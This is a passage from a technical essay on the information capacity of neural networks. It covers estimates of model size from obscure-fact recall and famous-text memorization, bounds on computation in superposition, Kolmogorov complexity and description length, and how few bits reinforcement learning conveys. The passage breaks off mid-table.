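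The reanalysis pointed out that the contrast is somewhat misleading, because most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range makes a weak correlation more likely. When Li estimated the size of each left-out model, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. Total parameters are still the better predictor, but by a smaller margin.

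Li also found that newer models did not know more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. The comparison covered 96 open-weight models released between September 2023 and April 2026. At a given size, scores changed by −0.1 percentage points per month (95% interval −0.31 to +0.08). The Densing Law, which holds that the parameters needed for a given level of ability halve every few months, would predict a gain of about 1.2 points per month. Even at the top of the interval, a year of progress would raise scores only as much as an increase in size of about 18%.

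On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that demands more reasoning, scores rose by about 2 points per month for models of a given size. In the reanalysis, the trend in factual recall stayed close to zero with and without the floor, and with adjustments for each developer and model family.

A fixed limit on bits per parameter would produce this flat trend, but the trend could also arise if developers focused training on reasoning and did little to teach their models obscure facts. The comparison also covers less than three years, during which nearly all developers used similar training methods. It is good evidence that the improvements that raised other scores did not improve factual recall, but it doesn't show that the models had stored as many facts as they could.

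### Whether recall gives a lower bound

The counting argument sets a true minimum size for any model that recalls a given set of random facts, but for these questions the minimum is tiny. Li calculates that a founding year takes about 9 bits if it could be any of 500 years. At 9 bits each, the 1,400 answers total 12,600 bits, which fit in 788 16-bit parameters. The estimates in the trillions also assume that a model that can answer these questions knows a vast number of other, similarly obscure facts.

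Testing a model on a random sample from a known collection of facts would justify a larger minimum. Suppose a model correctly answered 10% of questions drawn at random from Wikidata's 15 billion facts, and each correct answer carried 9 bits the model could not have guessed or worked out. The model would then have stored about 13.5 billion bits, which would require at least 840 million 16-bit parameters, or about 6.8 billion at the 2 bits per parameter measured in training. Neither figure would depend on how other models score on a test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* instead selected its questions based on which reference models could answer them.

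The fitted line gives the typical size of an open model with a certain score, so about half of the open models with that score are smaller. In the first version, a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia scored as well as a typical model of about 490 billion, so the estimate would have been seven times too high as a lower bound. *Llama 4 Scout*, by contrast, has 109 billion parameters but scored like a model of 18 billion. The lower end of the interval is a safer minimum, but only if closed models deviate from the line in the same way as open ones.

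Refusals generally make a model look too small. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* scored 72.6% in the revised test, and its successor *Claude Sonnet 4* scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. Under the formula, this gap in scores would imply a 22-fold difference in size. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds. But the open models used to fit the formula also refuse some questions they could answer, so a closed model that refuses less than they do will look too large.

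Differences in training data can raise or lower the estimate. A model's chance of recalling a fact depends on how often its training text states that fact, and the subject's fame can be a poor guide to this. Models knew the founding years of academic journals about 20 percentage points more often than the journals' presence on Wikipedia would predict, and those of towns and other places 31 points less often. Li suggests this is because citations constantly repeat a journal's details, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of one page. If so, a network trained on more academic papers would score higher than another of the same size.

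A model can also fail to recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact and having it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To count as recalling the fact, the model had to answer four questions without the passage, including two that asked for the fact in reverse. Leading models stored popular and obscure facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but their recall rates for the two often differed by more than 25 points. Models also had trouble producing the answers to reverse questions, although in multiple-choice form they recognized the right answer as often as they did for direct questions.

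For facts like these, a cutoff in recall partly reflects how hard the facts are to retrieve. A test of short questions would then understate what a model has stored, especially for the obscure facts that distinguish large models from each other. This may not apply to the hardest questions in Li's test, because facts from Wikipedia are relatively likely to appear in training data. The passage may also contain clues that help a model guess, though the researchers tried to exclude easily guessed facts.

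### Bounds from famous texts

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, sought lower bounds on model size rather than best estimates. The method uses 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, on the assumption that they appear about equally often in every general-purpose model's training data. Each model predicts the next word after fragments of 4 to 24 tokens. The method compares each model's accuracy on these texts with its accuracy on four obscure recent ones and combines all the results into a single number.

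Among 19 open models that use all their parameters on every token, this number accounted for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of size. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the model's actual size. The lower bound is therefore half the estimate, or the size of the largest of the 19 models that the unknown model clearly outperforms, if that is higher.

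The bounds held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models tested, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Halving the estimates as a safety margin was necessary because *WizardLM-2*, which has 176 billion parameters, had an estimate of 302 billion before halving. The assumptions could also fail if a developer repeated classic literature unusually often in training, which would make a small model look large.

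For closed models, the bounds are below the estimates in the first version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, mostly by a wide margin:

| Model | Lower bound from famous texts | Estimate from obscure facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 5.3 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.0 trillion |
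| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 104 billion | 207 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion | 65 billion |

These lower bounds can be far below a model's actual size, so the two columns are consistent. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Pro* has a trillion parameters, but its bound was 111 billion, the same as for *GPT-4.1* and *GPT-5.4*. The comparison with the 19 known models also cannot give a bound above 405 billion, the size of the largest.

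## How many distinct computations a network can hold

Besides recalling facts, networks combine intermediate results into new ones. The parameters determine which results are combined, so the number of different results a network can compute also has a limit. This limit depends more on the number of parameters than on the number of neurons.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate result, that a network represents internally, such as whether a text is in French. In the simplest picture, the activity of a layer with *n* neurons is a list of *n* numbers, or a point in *n*-dimensional space. Each feature has a direction in that space, and the layer's activity is the sum of the directions of all active features. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each number in the activity by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adding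 the products.

Features don't interfere with each other when their directions are at right angles, but *n* dimensions have room for only *n* such directions. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks do this when features are sparse, meaning each one is rarely active.

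Far more directions can be nearly at right angles to each other than exactly at right angles. Two directions made of *n* random plus and minus signs, one per neuron, and scaled to length one overlap by more than δ with a probability of at most 2e^(−δ²n/2). Summing this probability over all pairs shows that about e^(δ²n/4) directions can exist with no two overlapping by more than δ. For 10,000 neurons and overlaps of at most 0.1, this gives about 72 billion directions, and doubling the number of neurons squares that number. If at most four features are active, an inactive feature has a reading of at most 0.4 and an active one has a reading of at least 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them.

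Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use a standard result to show that when features far outnumber neurons, the typical interference between two features cannot fall below about 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, this minimum is about 0.01. They found that random directions already reach it, so nobody has to design them.

### Why computing costs more than representing

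The simplest new feature is the AND of two yes-or-no features. One ReLU neuron can compute it by adding the two inputs and subtracting 1, so that it outputs 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. Computing a million ANDs this way, with one neuron for each, takes a million neurons.

Suppose a network computes the AND of a million different pairs of its 10,000 inputs, and only two inputs are active at a time. At most one AND is then true, and 20 bits are enough to identify it, so a small layer can represent the result. But however compactly the layer represents each result, the parameters must still specify which two inputs each AND combines.

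Adler and Shavit used this difference to derive a lower bound in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, which they have since revised. Their network has *m* inputs and *m′* outputs. A task is an ordered list of *m′* different pairs of inputs, and the *i*-th output must be the AND of the *i*-th pair. The same layout must handle every possible list, with only the parameters changing.

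The general counting bound says that the parameters must hold at least as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of tasks. Even a fixed set of *m′* pairs has *m′*! possible orders, and log₂(*m′*!) grows in proportion to *m′* log *m′*. If each parameter holds a constant number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast. A network with a fixed number of layers and *n* neurons in each has on the order of *n*² parameters, so *n* must grow at least as fast as √(*m′* log *m′*). Equivalently, *n* neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features.

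In the example, 10,000 inputs form 49,995,000 pairs, so specifying one pair takes about 25.6 bits and specifying a million pairs takes about 25.6 million bits. At 16 bits per parameter, the network needs at least 1.6 million parameters. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts, it needs 12.8 million. Two square weight matrices with 12.8 million parameters in total have about 2,530 neurons per layer, which is far fewer than a million neurons but far more than the network would need just to represent the result.

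### Errors and unordered outputs

A million pairs are only 2% of all possible pairs, so if two random inputs are active, a network that always outputs "no" is correct about 98% of the time without any parameters. To keep such a network from scoring well, Adler and Shavit measure errors only on input patterns that make exactly one of the chosen ANDs true. They also fix the set of pairs and count only its possible orderings, so the task becomes matching a million input patterns with a million outputs.

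As in the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, allowing 10% errors means counting only orders that differ from each other on more than 20% of inputs. This reduces the minimum from 18.5 million bits to 14.5 million.

The bound falls further if the outputs can appear in any order, because the parameters then only have to specify a set of pairs:

| What the parameters must specify (10,000 inputs) | Minimum bits | Parameters at 2 bits each |
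|---|---|---|
| A million pairs and their order | 25.6 million | 12.8 million |
| Only the order of a million known pairs | 18.5 million | 9.2 million |
| The same, with 10% errors | 14.5 million | 7.3 million |
| A million pairs in any order | 7.1 million | 3.5 million |
| Half of all pairs in any order | 50 million | 25 million |
| All pairs in any order | 0 | 0 |

If the order of the ANDs is ignored, each AND requires 7.1 bits when the network computes one pair in 50, and 2 bits when it computes half of them. Computing every pair requires no bits, because only one such set exists. The lower bound is much weaker if errors are also allowed. For error rates below one in eight, Adler and Shavit's proof gives about 0.18 bits per AND, or 180,000 bits for a million ANDs.

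The ordered version suits a network's final outputs, since users need each answer in a known place. Training can put intermediate results anywhere inside the network, so the unordered version is probably the better estimate for those.

### Building ANDs from shared neurons

Adler and Shavit also designed networks that come close to their lower bound. For each AND, they draw a random set of neurons and connect both inputs to every neuron in the set. Each neuron adds up its inputs and subtracts 1, so the set switches on when both inputs are active.

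The sets overlap, so the wrong pair of inputs can also switch on a few neurons in a set. The next step therefore averages over the set. If 2 of 20 neurons are on by accident, the average is 0.1, and a threshold reduces it to zero.

Storing one average for each AND would again take a million neurons, so the network immediately compresses the averages into new random sets of neurons for the next layer. Averaging and compressing are both matrix multiplications, so the designer can multiply the two large matrices beforehand and keep only the resulting *n* by *n* matrix.

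This method fails for inputs that take part in more than about the fourth root of *m′* ANDs, because they would connect to too many neurons. For a million ANDs, the limit is about 32, while the average input in the example takes part in 200. Adler and Shavit give each input above the limit a random set of neurons, and compute the AND of two such inputs on the neurons that their sets share. They use another variant for ANDs that combine an input above the limit with one below it.

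According to the theorems, the construction needs neurons per layer in proportion to √*m′* log *m′* and parameters in proportion to *m′*(log *m′*)². The parameter count therefore exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about log *m′*. If the unknown constant were 1, a million ANDs would take about 20,000 neurons per layer. The designer can test every pair of active inputs and draw new sets if any pair fails, which lets many such networks follow one another without accumulating errors. The basic version allows only two active inputs, and the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of active inputs.

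Sharing neurons through superposition makes the layer smaller, but it doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to specify which inputs go together. A layer with one neuron per AND would have 10 billion parameters, but nearly all of them would be zero. Listing the two inputs of every neuron takes about 25.6 million bits, the same as the minimum.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, extended these methods from ANDs to whole networks and similarly found that the number of small networks that fit inside a large one depends on the small networks' total number of parameters rather than their number of neurons.

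### Computing every AND at once

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that computes the AND of every pair of *m* inputs. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and switches on when at least two of them are active. A later layer reads the AND of a particular pair by averaging over the neurons connected to both inputs. If each input has its own coordinate in the input vector, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log *m*. If the inputs are in superposition, it grows roughly as √*m*.

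The number of pairs grows as *m*², so Adler and Shavit's bound would require the number of neurons to grow slightly faster than *m*. Hänni and colleagues' layer is far smaller, but it always performs the same task, and the counting bound for a single task is zero. If later layers use a particular million of these ANDs in a particular order, their parameters must take 25.6 million bits to specify which ones to read. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the same task, treats the readout as a stand-in for later layers that use a large share of the ANDs.

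The slow growth is also a poor guide to networks of practical size. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the formula for separate inputs contains the eighth power of log *m*. For a million inputs, this factor alone is about 25 billion.

In a deeper network, small errors in the readings could grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the computing layers with layers that push each reading back towards 0 or 1. To emulate a circuit with *m* intermediate results at each step, few of them active, their network needs roughly *m*^(2/3) neurons per layer. The construction works for all but a tiny fraction of inputs.

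Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random parameters already makes every AND readable. Being able to read a combination of features from a trained network's activity therefore does not show that training put it there or that the network uses it. The number of readable features can be much higher than the number of computations the network has learned.

### How reliable the outputs must be

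Published constructions are also judged by different criteria for success. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much the criterion matters in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*. In their model, a layer stores *m* features, *k* of them active, as a sum of random directions. For every pair of features, a separate unit adds the two readings and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Without interference, the total would be 0, 1 or 2, so 1.5 is an obvious threshold.

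A layer can be held to either of two standards on random inputs. The first requires the expected number of wrong answers to approach zero, and the second requires the probability that every answer is right to approach one. A layer can meet the second but not the first because errors come in clusters. If the layer misreads one feature, every AND that uses that feature can be wrong, so a very rare input may produce enough errors to keep the expected number from approaching zero.

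For 10 active features among 10,000, Li and colleagues' formulas give these widths for the stored vector:

| Standard | Threshold 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors close to zero | 1,840 | 1,230 |
| All answers almost certainly right | 1,660 | 1,150 |

The formulas are exact only in the limit of many active features, so the numbers are rough. Raising the threshold helps because pairs with one active feature far outnumber pairs with two. With enough inactive features, the gap between the two standards grows to a factor of two, and the best threshold saves a factor of four.

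The choice of standard therefore changes the width by only a modest factor, so it cannot explain why Hänni and colleagues need so many fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's bound requires. Shi and colleagues note that thresholding makes an approximate readout exact if its errors are below one half. The main difference is whether the network computes a fixed set of ANDs or any list someone might choose. Li and colleagues count only the width of the stored vector, while each of the 50 million ANDs in this example has its own readout unit.

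### Whether trained networks compute this way

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for shared neurons in small trained networks. One network, with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons, was trained to report whether both inputs in any of eight pairs were active. The two inputs of each pair ended up with positive weights on the same neurons. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, shared six neurons, some of which also served other pairs. This overlap resembles Adler and Shavit's construction, even though the network had enough neurons to give every pair its own. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping solutions because they far outnumber solutions without overlap.

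In a harder test, networks with 32 inputs had to report whether all four inputs were active in any group on a list of four-input groups. Errors on the training data began when the number of groups reached the number of hidden neurons, which was 16, 32 or 64. This is consistent with a limit of *n*²/log *n*, because the number of inputs was fixed, so the number of parameters also grew only in proportion to the number of hidden neurons. Specifying 64 random groups takes about 670 bits, and the largest network had 2,177 parameters, so errors began at about 0.3 bits per parameter, nearly the same as in the two smaller networks. This is lower than most measured capacities for facts, but training was short, and errors begin before a network holds as much as it can.

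*Toy Models of Superposition* found a small network that shared neurons to compute the absolute values of its inputs. Later experiments tested whether 50 neurons could learn to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs. Shi and colleagues recount that a 2025 experiment seemed to show that they could, but a follow-up traced the network's advantage to an unintended extra term in the task.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed that term and found that the result depended on how training measured errors. When they trained on the squared error, the network computed half of the functions perfectly and did not compute the rest. When they trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. To see why, suppose the network can have either an error of 1 on half of the functions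 and 0 on the rest, or an error of 0.75 on all of them. The average squared error is 0.5 in the first case and 0.56 in the second, so training on it favours computing only half. The average fourth power is 0.5 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, so training on that favours computing all of them.

In the network that shared neurons between inputs, each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When the experimenters moved the activity from one input's neurons to another's, the strongest output changed from the first input's to the second's in every test. This is good evidence that the network used overlapping sets of neurons like those in the constructions. But it computed only twice as many functions as it had neurons, and its outputs were systematically too small. Language models train on codelength rather than either of these error measures, so it is unclear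 which solution their training favours.

The evidence from language models is less direct. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that models tolerate small changes to their internal activity better in some directions than in others. Layers that correct errors, like those of Hänni and colleagues, could produce this tolerance, but the tolerance doesn't show what the models compute. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 matrices of directions, some from a language model and some from tools that estimate the features of such models. All 40 had more interference than random directions, by up to 20%. The excess almost disappeared when the researchers applied the same kind of tool to a model with random parameters. Trained models therefore seem to arrange their features less evenly than the constructions do.

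### Arbitrary wiring and patterns

The main objection to applying Adler and Shavit's bound to real networks is that it concerns a random list of pairs. Such a list is a collection of facts, and Shi and colleagues stress that a network for one specialized function can be smaller.

Many useful skills have regular wiring. For example, the grid that Wei's multiplication network received contains the AND of every digit of one binary number with every digit of the other. Two 4,096-digit numbers produce a grid of 16.8 million ANDs. One sentence can describe this grid, whereas an arbitrary ordered list of as many ANDs over the same 8,192 digits would take about 412 million bits to describe.

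Skills can also share parts. Suppose the 10,000 inputs in the earlier example form ten groups of 1,000, and the network computes 100,000 ANDs in each group, in the same arbitrary pattern. That is still a million ANDs, but describing the pattern takes only 1.9 million bits. Specifying which input goes where adds 0.12 million, for a total of about 2 million bits instead of 25.6 million. An ordinary layer would still need separate parameters for each group. The network saves parameters too only if its layout applies the same parameters repeatedly, as a transformer does for every token.

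Adler and Shavit suggest extending the bound to language models. Training one layout on the same *r* words in different orders might produce a substantially different function for nearly every order. If so, the parameters would need on the order of *r* log *r* bits. They don't prove this, and it cannot be true of models that train on far more words than they have parameters. Distinguishing every possible order of a trillion words takes about 38 trillion bits, but a model with a billion 16-bit parameters has only 16 billion. Vast numbers of orders must therefore produce the same function.

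Adler and Shavit also present their bound as a limit on compressing a network or training a smaller one to replace it. That follows only if the smaller network must preserve enough arbitrary wiring. Nobody has measured how much of a language model's wiring is arbitrary, and it can't be inferred from the number of features the model computes. Specifying a million ANDs can take 25.6 million bits, or almost none if a short rule generates the list.

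## The description length of a skill

The counting argument gives a lower bound of zero for any single function, so it can't determine how much storage a particular skill needs. That storage depends on the length of the shortest statement of the skill's rule, which Kolmogorov complexity defines exactly.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x*, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops. For a skill, *x* can be the table of correct outputs for every allowed input. K(x) depends on the programming language, but a program can run in a second language if it comes with an interpreter for the first, so the values in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of the interpreter. This difference matters little for an object as large as an encyclopedia. For addition, the interpreter can be far longer than the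 program, so a figure in bits means little unless the language is fixed.

A network's layout corresponds to the programming language and its parameters to the program. A working network with *P* parameters at *b* bits each therefore gives an upper bound:

K(skill) ≤ bP + bits needed to describe the layout and run it

The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given *y* as input. For example, the 47-character line of Python that prints the multiplication table also prints the addition table if you change its `*` to a `+`. Each line takes 376 bits on its own. If you already have the multiplication line, you can get the addition line from it with about 14 bits, 5.6 to identify which of the 47 characters to change and 8 to specify the new character, plus a fixed number of bits to indicate that the message is an edit.

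The two kinds of complexity are related by a simple inequality. Apart from a few bits for joining the two programs:

K(x) ≤ K(y) + K(x | y)

The 14 bits are therefore enough to specify the addition table only to someone who already has the loops, the printing and the number format. Further training of a language model is a similar edit, so the size of the update is an upper bound on K(skill | network), not on K(skill).

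### Why no large minimum is known

Each smaller network that can perform a skill lowers the upper bound on the number of parameters the skill needs. A sharp drop in accuracy below a certain size doesn't prove that the skill needs that many parameters. In the ten-digit addition contest run by Papailiopoulos, several entrants found that accuracy collapsed below about 800 parameters, but this was due to the early designs and training methods. Others then trained networks with as few as 62 parameters, mainly by sharing parameters between parts of the network and restricting the form of its matrices. Zarechnev (2026) reduced the number to 57 in *57 Parameters Is All You Need*.

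Proving a lower bound on K(x) requires ruling out every shorter program. Running them all doesn't work, because some never stop and no general method can identify which ones. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that for any consistent system of axioms whose proofs a computer can check, there is a number *L* such that the system cannot prove that any particular object has complexity greater than *L*. Yet all but finitely many objects do have complexity greater than *L*.

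The proof uses a program that goes through all possible proofs in order of length, stops at the first one that establishes "K(x) is greater than *L*" for some object *x*, and prints that *x*. Suppose the program takes 10,000 bits without the number *L*. If *L* is 11,000, writing it down takes another 14 bits, for a total of 10,014. If the system contained such a proof, this 10,014-bit program would print an object that the system had proved to need more than 11,000 bits. The system would then contradict itself, so no such proof exists.

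For a skill with no known short rule, such as writing a good summary, nobody could prove from ordinary axioms that every program for it takes at least a billion bits, even if that were true. This limit hardly matters for addition, because the known rule is already short.

Chaitin's theorem covers all programs, with unlimited running time. A minimum for one fixed network layout is easier to prove, because finite precision leaves a finite number of parameter settings to check. Five 16-bit parameters have 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, settings, and 30 have about 10¹⁴⁴, so checking them one by one soon becomes impossible. A mathematical argument could rule out all the settings at once, but the result would apply only to that layout.

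### When too little data forces a large model

Learning a skill may also take far more memory than the skill itself requires. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) constructs tasks in which any learner close to the best possible accuracy must store a fixed share of its training data. With *n* examples of *d* bits each, the model must hold a number of bits proportional to *n* times *d*. This is true for every training algorithm and every kind of model.

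In one of the tasks, the learner sorts strings of bits into categories. Suppose there are 1,000 categories and each string has 10,000 bits. In each category, about 350 positions always have the same values, and coin tosses determine the rest. The learner sees only one example per category, so it can't tell which positions are fixed. Its best strategy is to keep all the examples and assign each new string to the category of the closest one.

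A new string agrees with the stored example from its own category in about 5,175 positions, and with any other example in about 5,000. Chance shifts these numbers by about 50 either way. The margin is so small that the learner has to keep most of every example, even though more than 96% of each one is noise, and storing all the examples in full takes 10 million bits.

Someone who knew the fixed positions could store just 17 of them per category. A string from outside the category matches all 17 by chance once in 131,072 cases, so a string would be confused with any of the 999 other categories less than 1% of the time. Each position takes 13.3 bits to name and one bit for its value, so all 1,000 categories take about 243,000 bits, a fortieth of the 10 million.

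With more examples, the learner could compare them to find the fixed positions, and it would gradually need less memory. The large memory requirement therefore comes from the shortage of data, not from the skill. Brown and colleagues point out that a learner that knew the exact distribution in advance could ignore the training data.

Another of their tasks resembles language modelling. Each category has its own random string, and a training example contains that string up to a random point. At test time, the model gets the start of the same string and must predict the next bit. That bit can be at any position, so the model has to keep what it saw. For a single category with a noiseless 1,000-bit string, a model within one percentage point of the best accuracy must keep at least 430 of the roughly 500 bits it sees on average.

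Brown and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on artificial data from the sorting task. By querying a classifier, an attacker could reconstruct on average over 97% of the bits of an example that was the only one from its category. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) likewise finds that some high-dimensional tasks require memorization when only one training example is relevant to a question. Brown and colleagues assume in their proofs that the categories have nothing in common, which is unrealistic for language, but they expect weaker versions of their results to hold without this assumption.

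### Measuring codelength during training

Because K(x) is out of reach, researchers measure description lengths that a particular method achieves. A two-part code first describes a model and then describes the data with the model's help:

total length = L(model) + L(data | model)

For the multiplication table, the first part is 376 bits with the Python line or about 10,300 bits with Wei's 321-parameter network, and the second part is nearly zero. For a language model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters, the first part alone is 128 billion bits, which is far more than any saving on a few thousand exam questions.

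Prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential", avoids sending the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a network and the same training program. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She encodes the first answer using the network's current probabilities, and Bob decodes it with his copy. Both then train on that answer, so their networks stay identical, and move on to the next. At the end Bob has all the answers and the trained network. Alice has sent:

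prequential codelength = Σᵢ log₂(1 / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the network gave to the *i*-th answer after training on only the earlier ones. In this small example, the network learns a yes-or-no rule from eight answers:

| Answer | Probability given to the right answer | Bits sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.15 |
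| 6 | 95% | 0.07 |
| 7 | 98% | 0.03 |
| 8 | 99% | 0.01 |
| Total | | 3.1 |

Without learning, the answers would take 8 bits. The total of 3.1 bits is an upper bound on the description length of the answers, conditional on the starting network, the training program and the questions, which Alice and Bob already share. A different training method or order of questions would give a different total.

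The codelength also depends on how much computation the learner can do. The table printed by the 77-character line with seed 7 can be described in 616 bits, but a network trained on its entries would be unlikely to discover the generator, so the table's codelength for that network would stay near 133,000 bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduces epiplexity as a measure for such cases. It is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer.

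### Excess description length

Some of the bits Alice sends teach the network something that helps with new questions, and the rest are noise that it could never have predicted. Donoway and colleagues separate the two by subtracting the codelength that the finished network would need for the same number of new answers:

excess description length = prequential codelength − n × (average bits per new answer after training)

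In the example, the finished network gives each right answer a probability of 99%, so eight new answers would take about 0.1 bits to encode. The excess description length (EDL) is 3.0 bits.

With random labels, EDL is zero on average. A network can memorize 1,000 coin tosses, but encoding each new toss still takes one bit, as it did before training, so the difference is zero. A capacity measurement would give 1,000 stored bits. EDL measures only what carries over to new examples, and it can be negative if training worsens predictions on those examples.

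The same skill can have very different EDLs in two networks. Suppose one network considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and each answer rules out half of those that remain. It needs ten answers, or 10 bits, to find the right rule. Another network has already narrowed the choice to four rules, so it needs only 2 bits. Both might have guessed at random before training, yet they end up with the same skill. Donoway and colleagues call the second case elicitation, which means drawing out an ability the network already has, and contrast it with teaching a new one.

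A single yes-or-no answer can convey more than one bit. If only one of the 1,024 rules says "yes" to a question, a "yes" has a codelength of 10 bits and identifies the rule. But a "no" is 1,023 times as likely and conveys almost nothing, so the average is about 0.01 bits. Donoway and colleagues cap a single example's contribution to EDL at the logarithm of the number of possible answers, which is one bit here. In this example, the cap holds for the average over possible answers, but a "yes" exceeds it.

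Donoway and colleagues expect teaching and elicitation to look different as the amount of data grows. Suppose a model is being taught a task that combines 100 separate concepts, and each example shows one at random. It takes about 519 examples on average to see them all, and until then each example may contribute more than the last. In elicitation, a handful of examples should bring most of the gain. Learning the format of the answers can also cause rapid early progress, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

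*Bits That Count* (2026) tested this on language models of several families and sizes, with tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching did to reach comparable performance. Sometimes a few bits from a single example produced a large part of a model's best score. Controlled experiments linked the difference to what the model already knew about the task, which makes it less likely that the difference arose only because some tasks were easier.

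*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measured the same thing by limiting the number of trained parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and one with all its parameters trained. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits and 10,000 hold 160,000. Like the contest records for addition, these are upper bounds, since choosing the parameters better might close as much of the gap with fewer of them.

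### What a reward can teach

Supervised training shows a model the full correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. If the program returns only right or wrong, each attempt supplies at most one bit about the correct answer, and it supplies a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, each attempt supplies an average of 0.08 bits.

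Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) used this argument to predict that reinforcement learning needs very small adapters. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for that model, with rank 1, has 3 million parameters and could hold about 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. As predicted, training this adapter worked as well as training the full network. But in supervised training, low-rank adapters did worse than full training once the dataset became too large for them.

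The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that so few bits can produce the large gains from reinforcement learning because all of them concern success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting every word of a text does not. So few bits are enough only if the model is already close to the solution. Learning a language from scratch by reinforcement learning would take far too many bits.

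Tan and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning by using each to train the same design of adapter, with 2.2 million parameters, on 2,000 three-digit additions. The starting model got 77% of new additions right, and both methods raised this to about 94%. To estimate how much each adapter had stored about its particular examples, they measured how much better it compressed the answers to those examples than unseen ones, then subtracted the same figure for adapters trained on other additions. The adapters stored about 193 bits with supervised training and about 57 with reinforcement learning, far less than the millions of bits such an adapter can hold.

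The data for a second task also contained planted secrets, such as a random two-digit code for a certain user. Nothing else in the data revealed the code, so the adapter had to memorize it. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60% of those in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none of the bits in either.

A reward can reinforce only an answer that the model produces. An answer with a codelength of *c* bits comes up about once in 2^c attempts, so each additional bit doubles the expected number of attempts. For two-digit secrets that appeared 64 times in the data, the starting codelength averaged 9.1 bits, or one success in about 550 attempts. The model made 1,536 attempts at each secret and produced the correct one between 0 and 10 times. An eight-digit secret would take around 90 million attempts even with uniform guessing, and the model never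 produced one.

Training had some effect on the two-digit secrets, even though their result was zero. The code that the model guessed correctly ten times became slightly more likely, and its codelength fell by 0.48 bits. But Tan and colleagues count a secret as partly stored only when its codelength drops below the 6.6 bits of a uniform guess among two-digit codes, and none did. In the addition task, where the model usually produced the right answer already, reinforcement learning did store some information about its examples.

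### Better reasoning from 13 parameters

If a reward supplies so little information, an update could be much smaller than even a rank-1 adapter. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how small an update can be. Morris also led the study that measured 3.6 bits per parameter.

Their method, TinyLoRA, first finds the strongest directions in each of the frozen network's matrices. It then changes each matrix only along these directions, using a weighted sum of fixed random patterns. Only the weights in this sum are trainable, and all the matrices can share them, so the whole update can consist of a single number. The table shows results for a version of *Qwen2.5* with 7.6 billion parameters after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. GSM8K is a test of school-level word problems, and AIME is a competition for strong high-school students.

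| Trained parameters | Size of update at 16 bits | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
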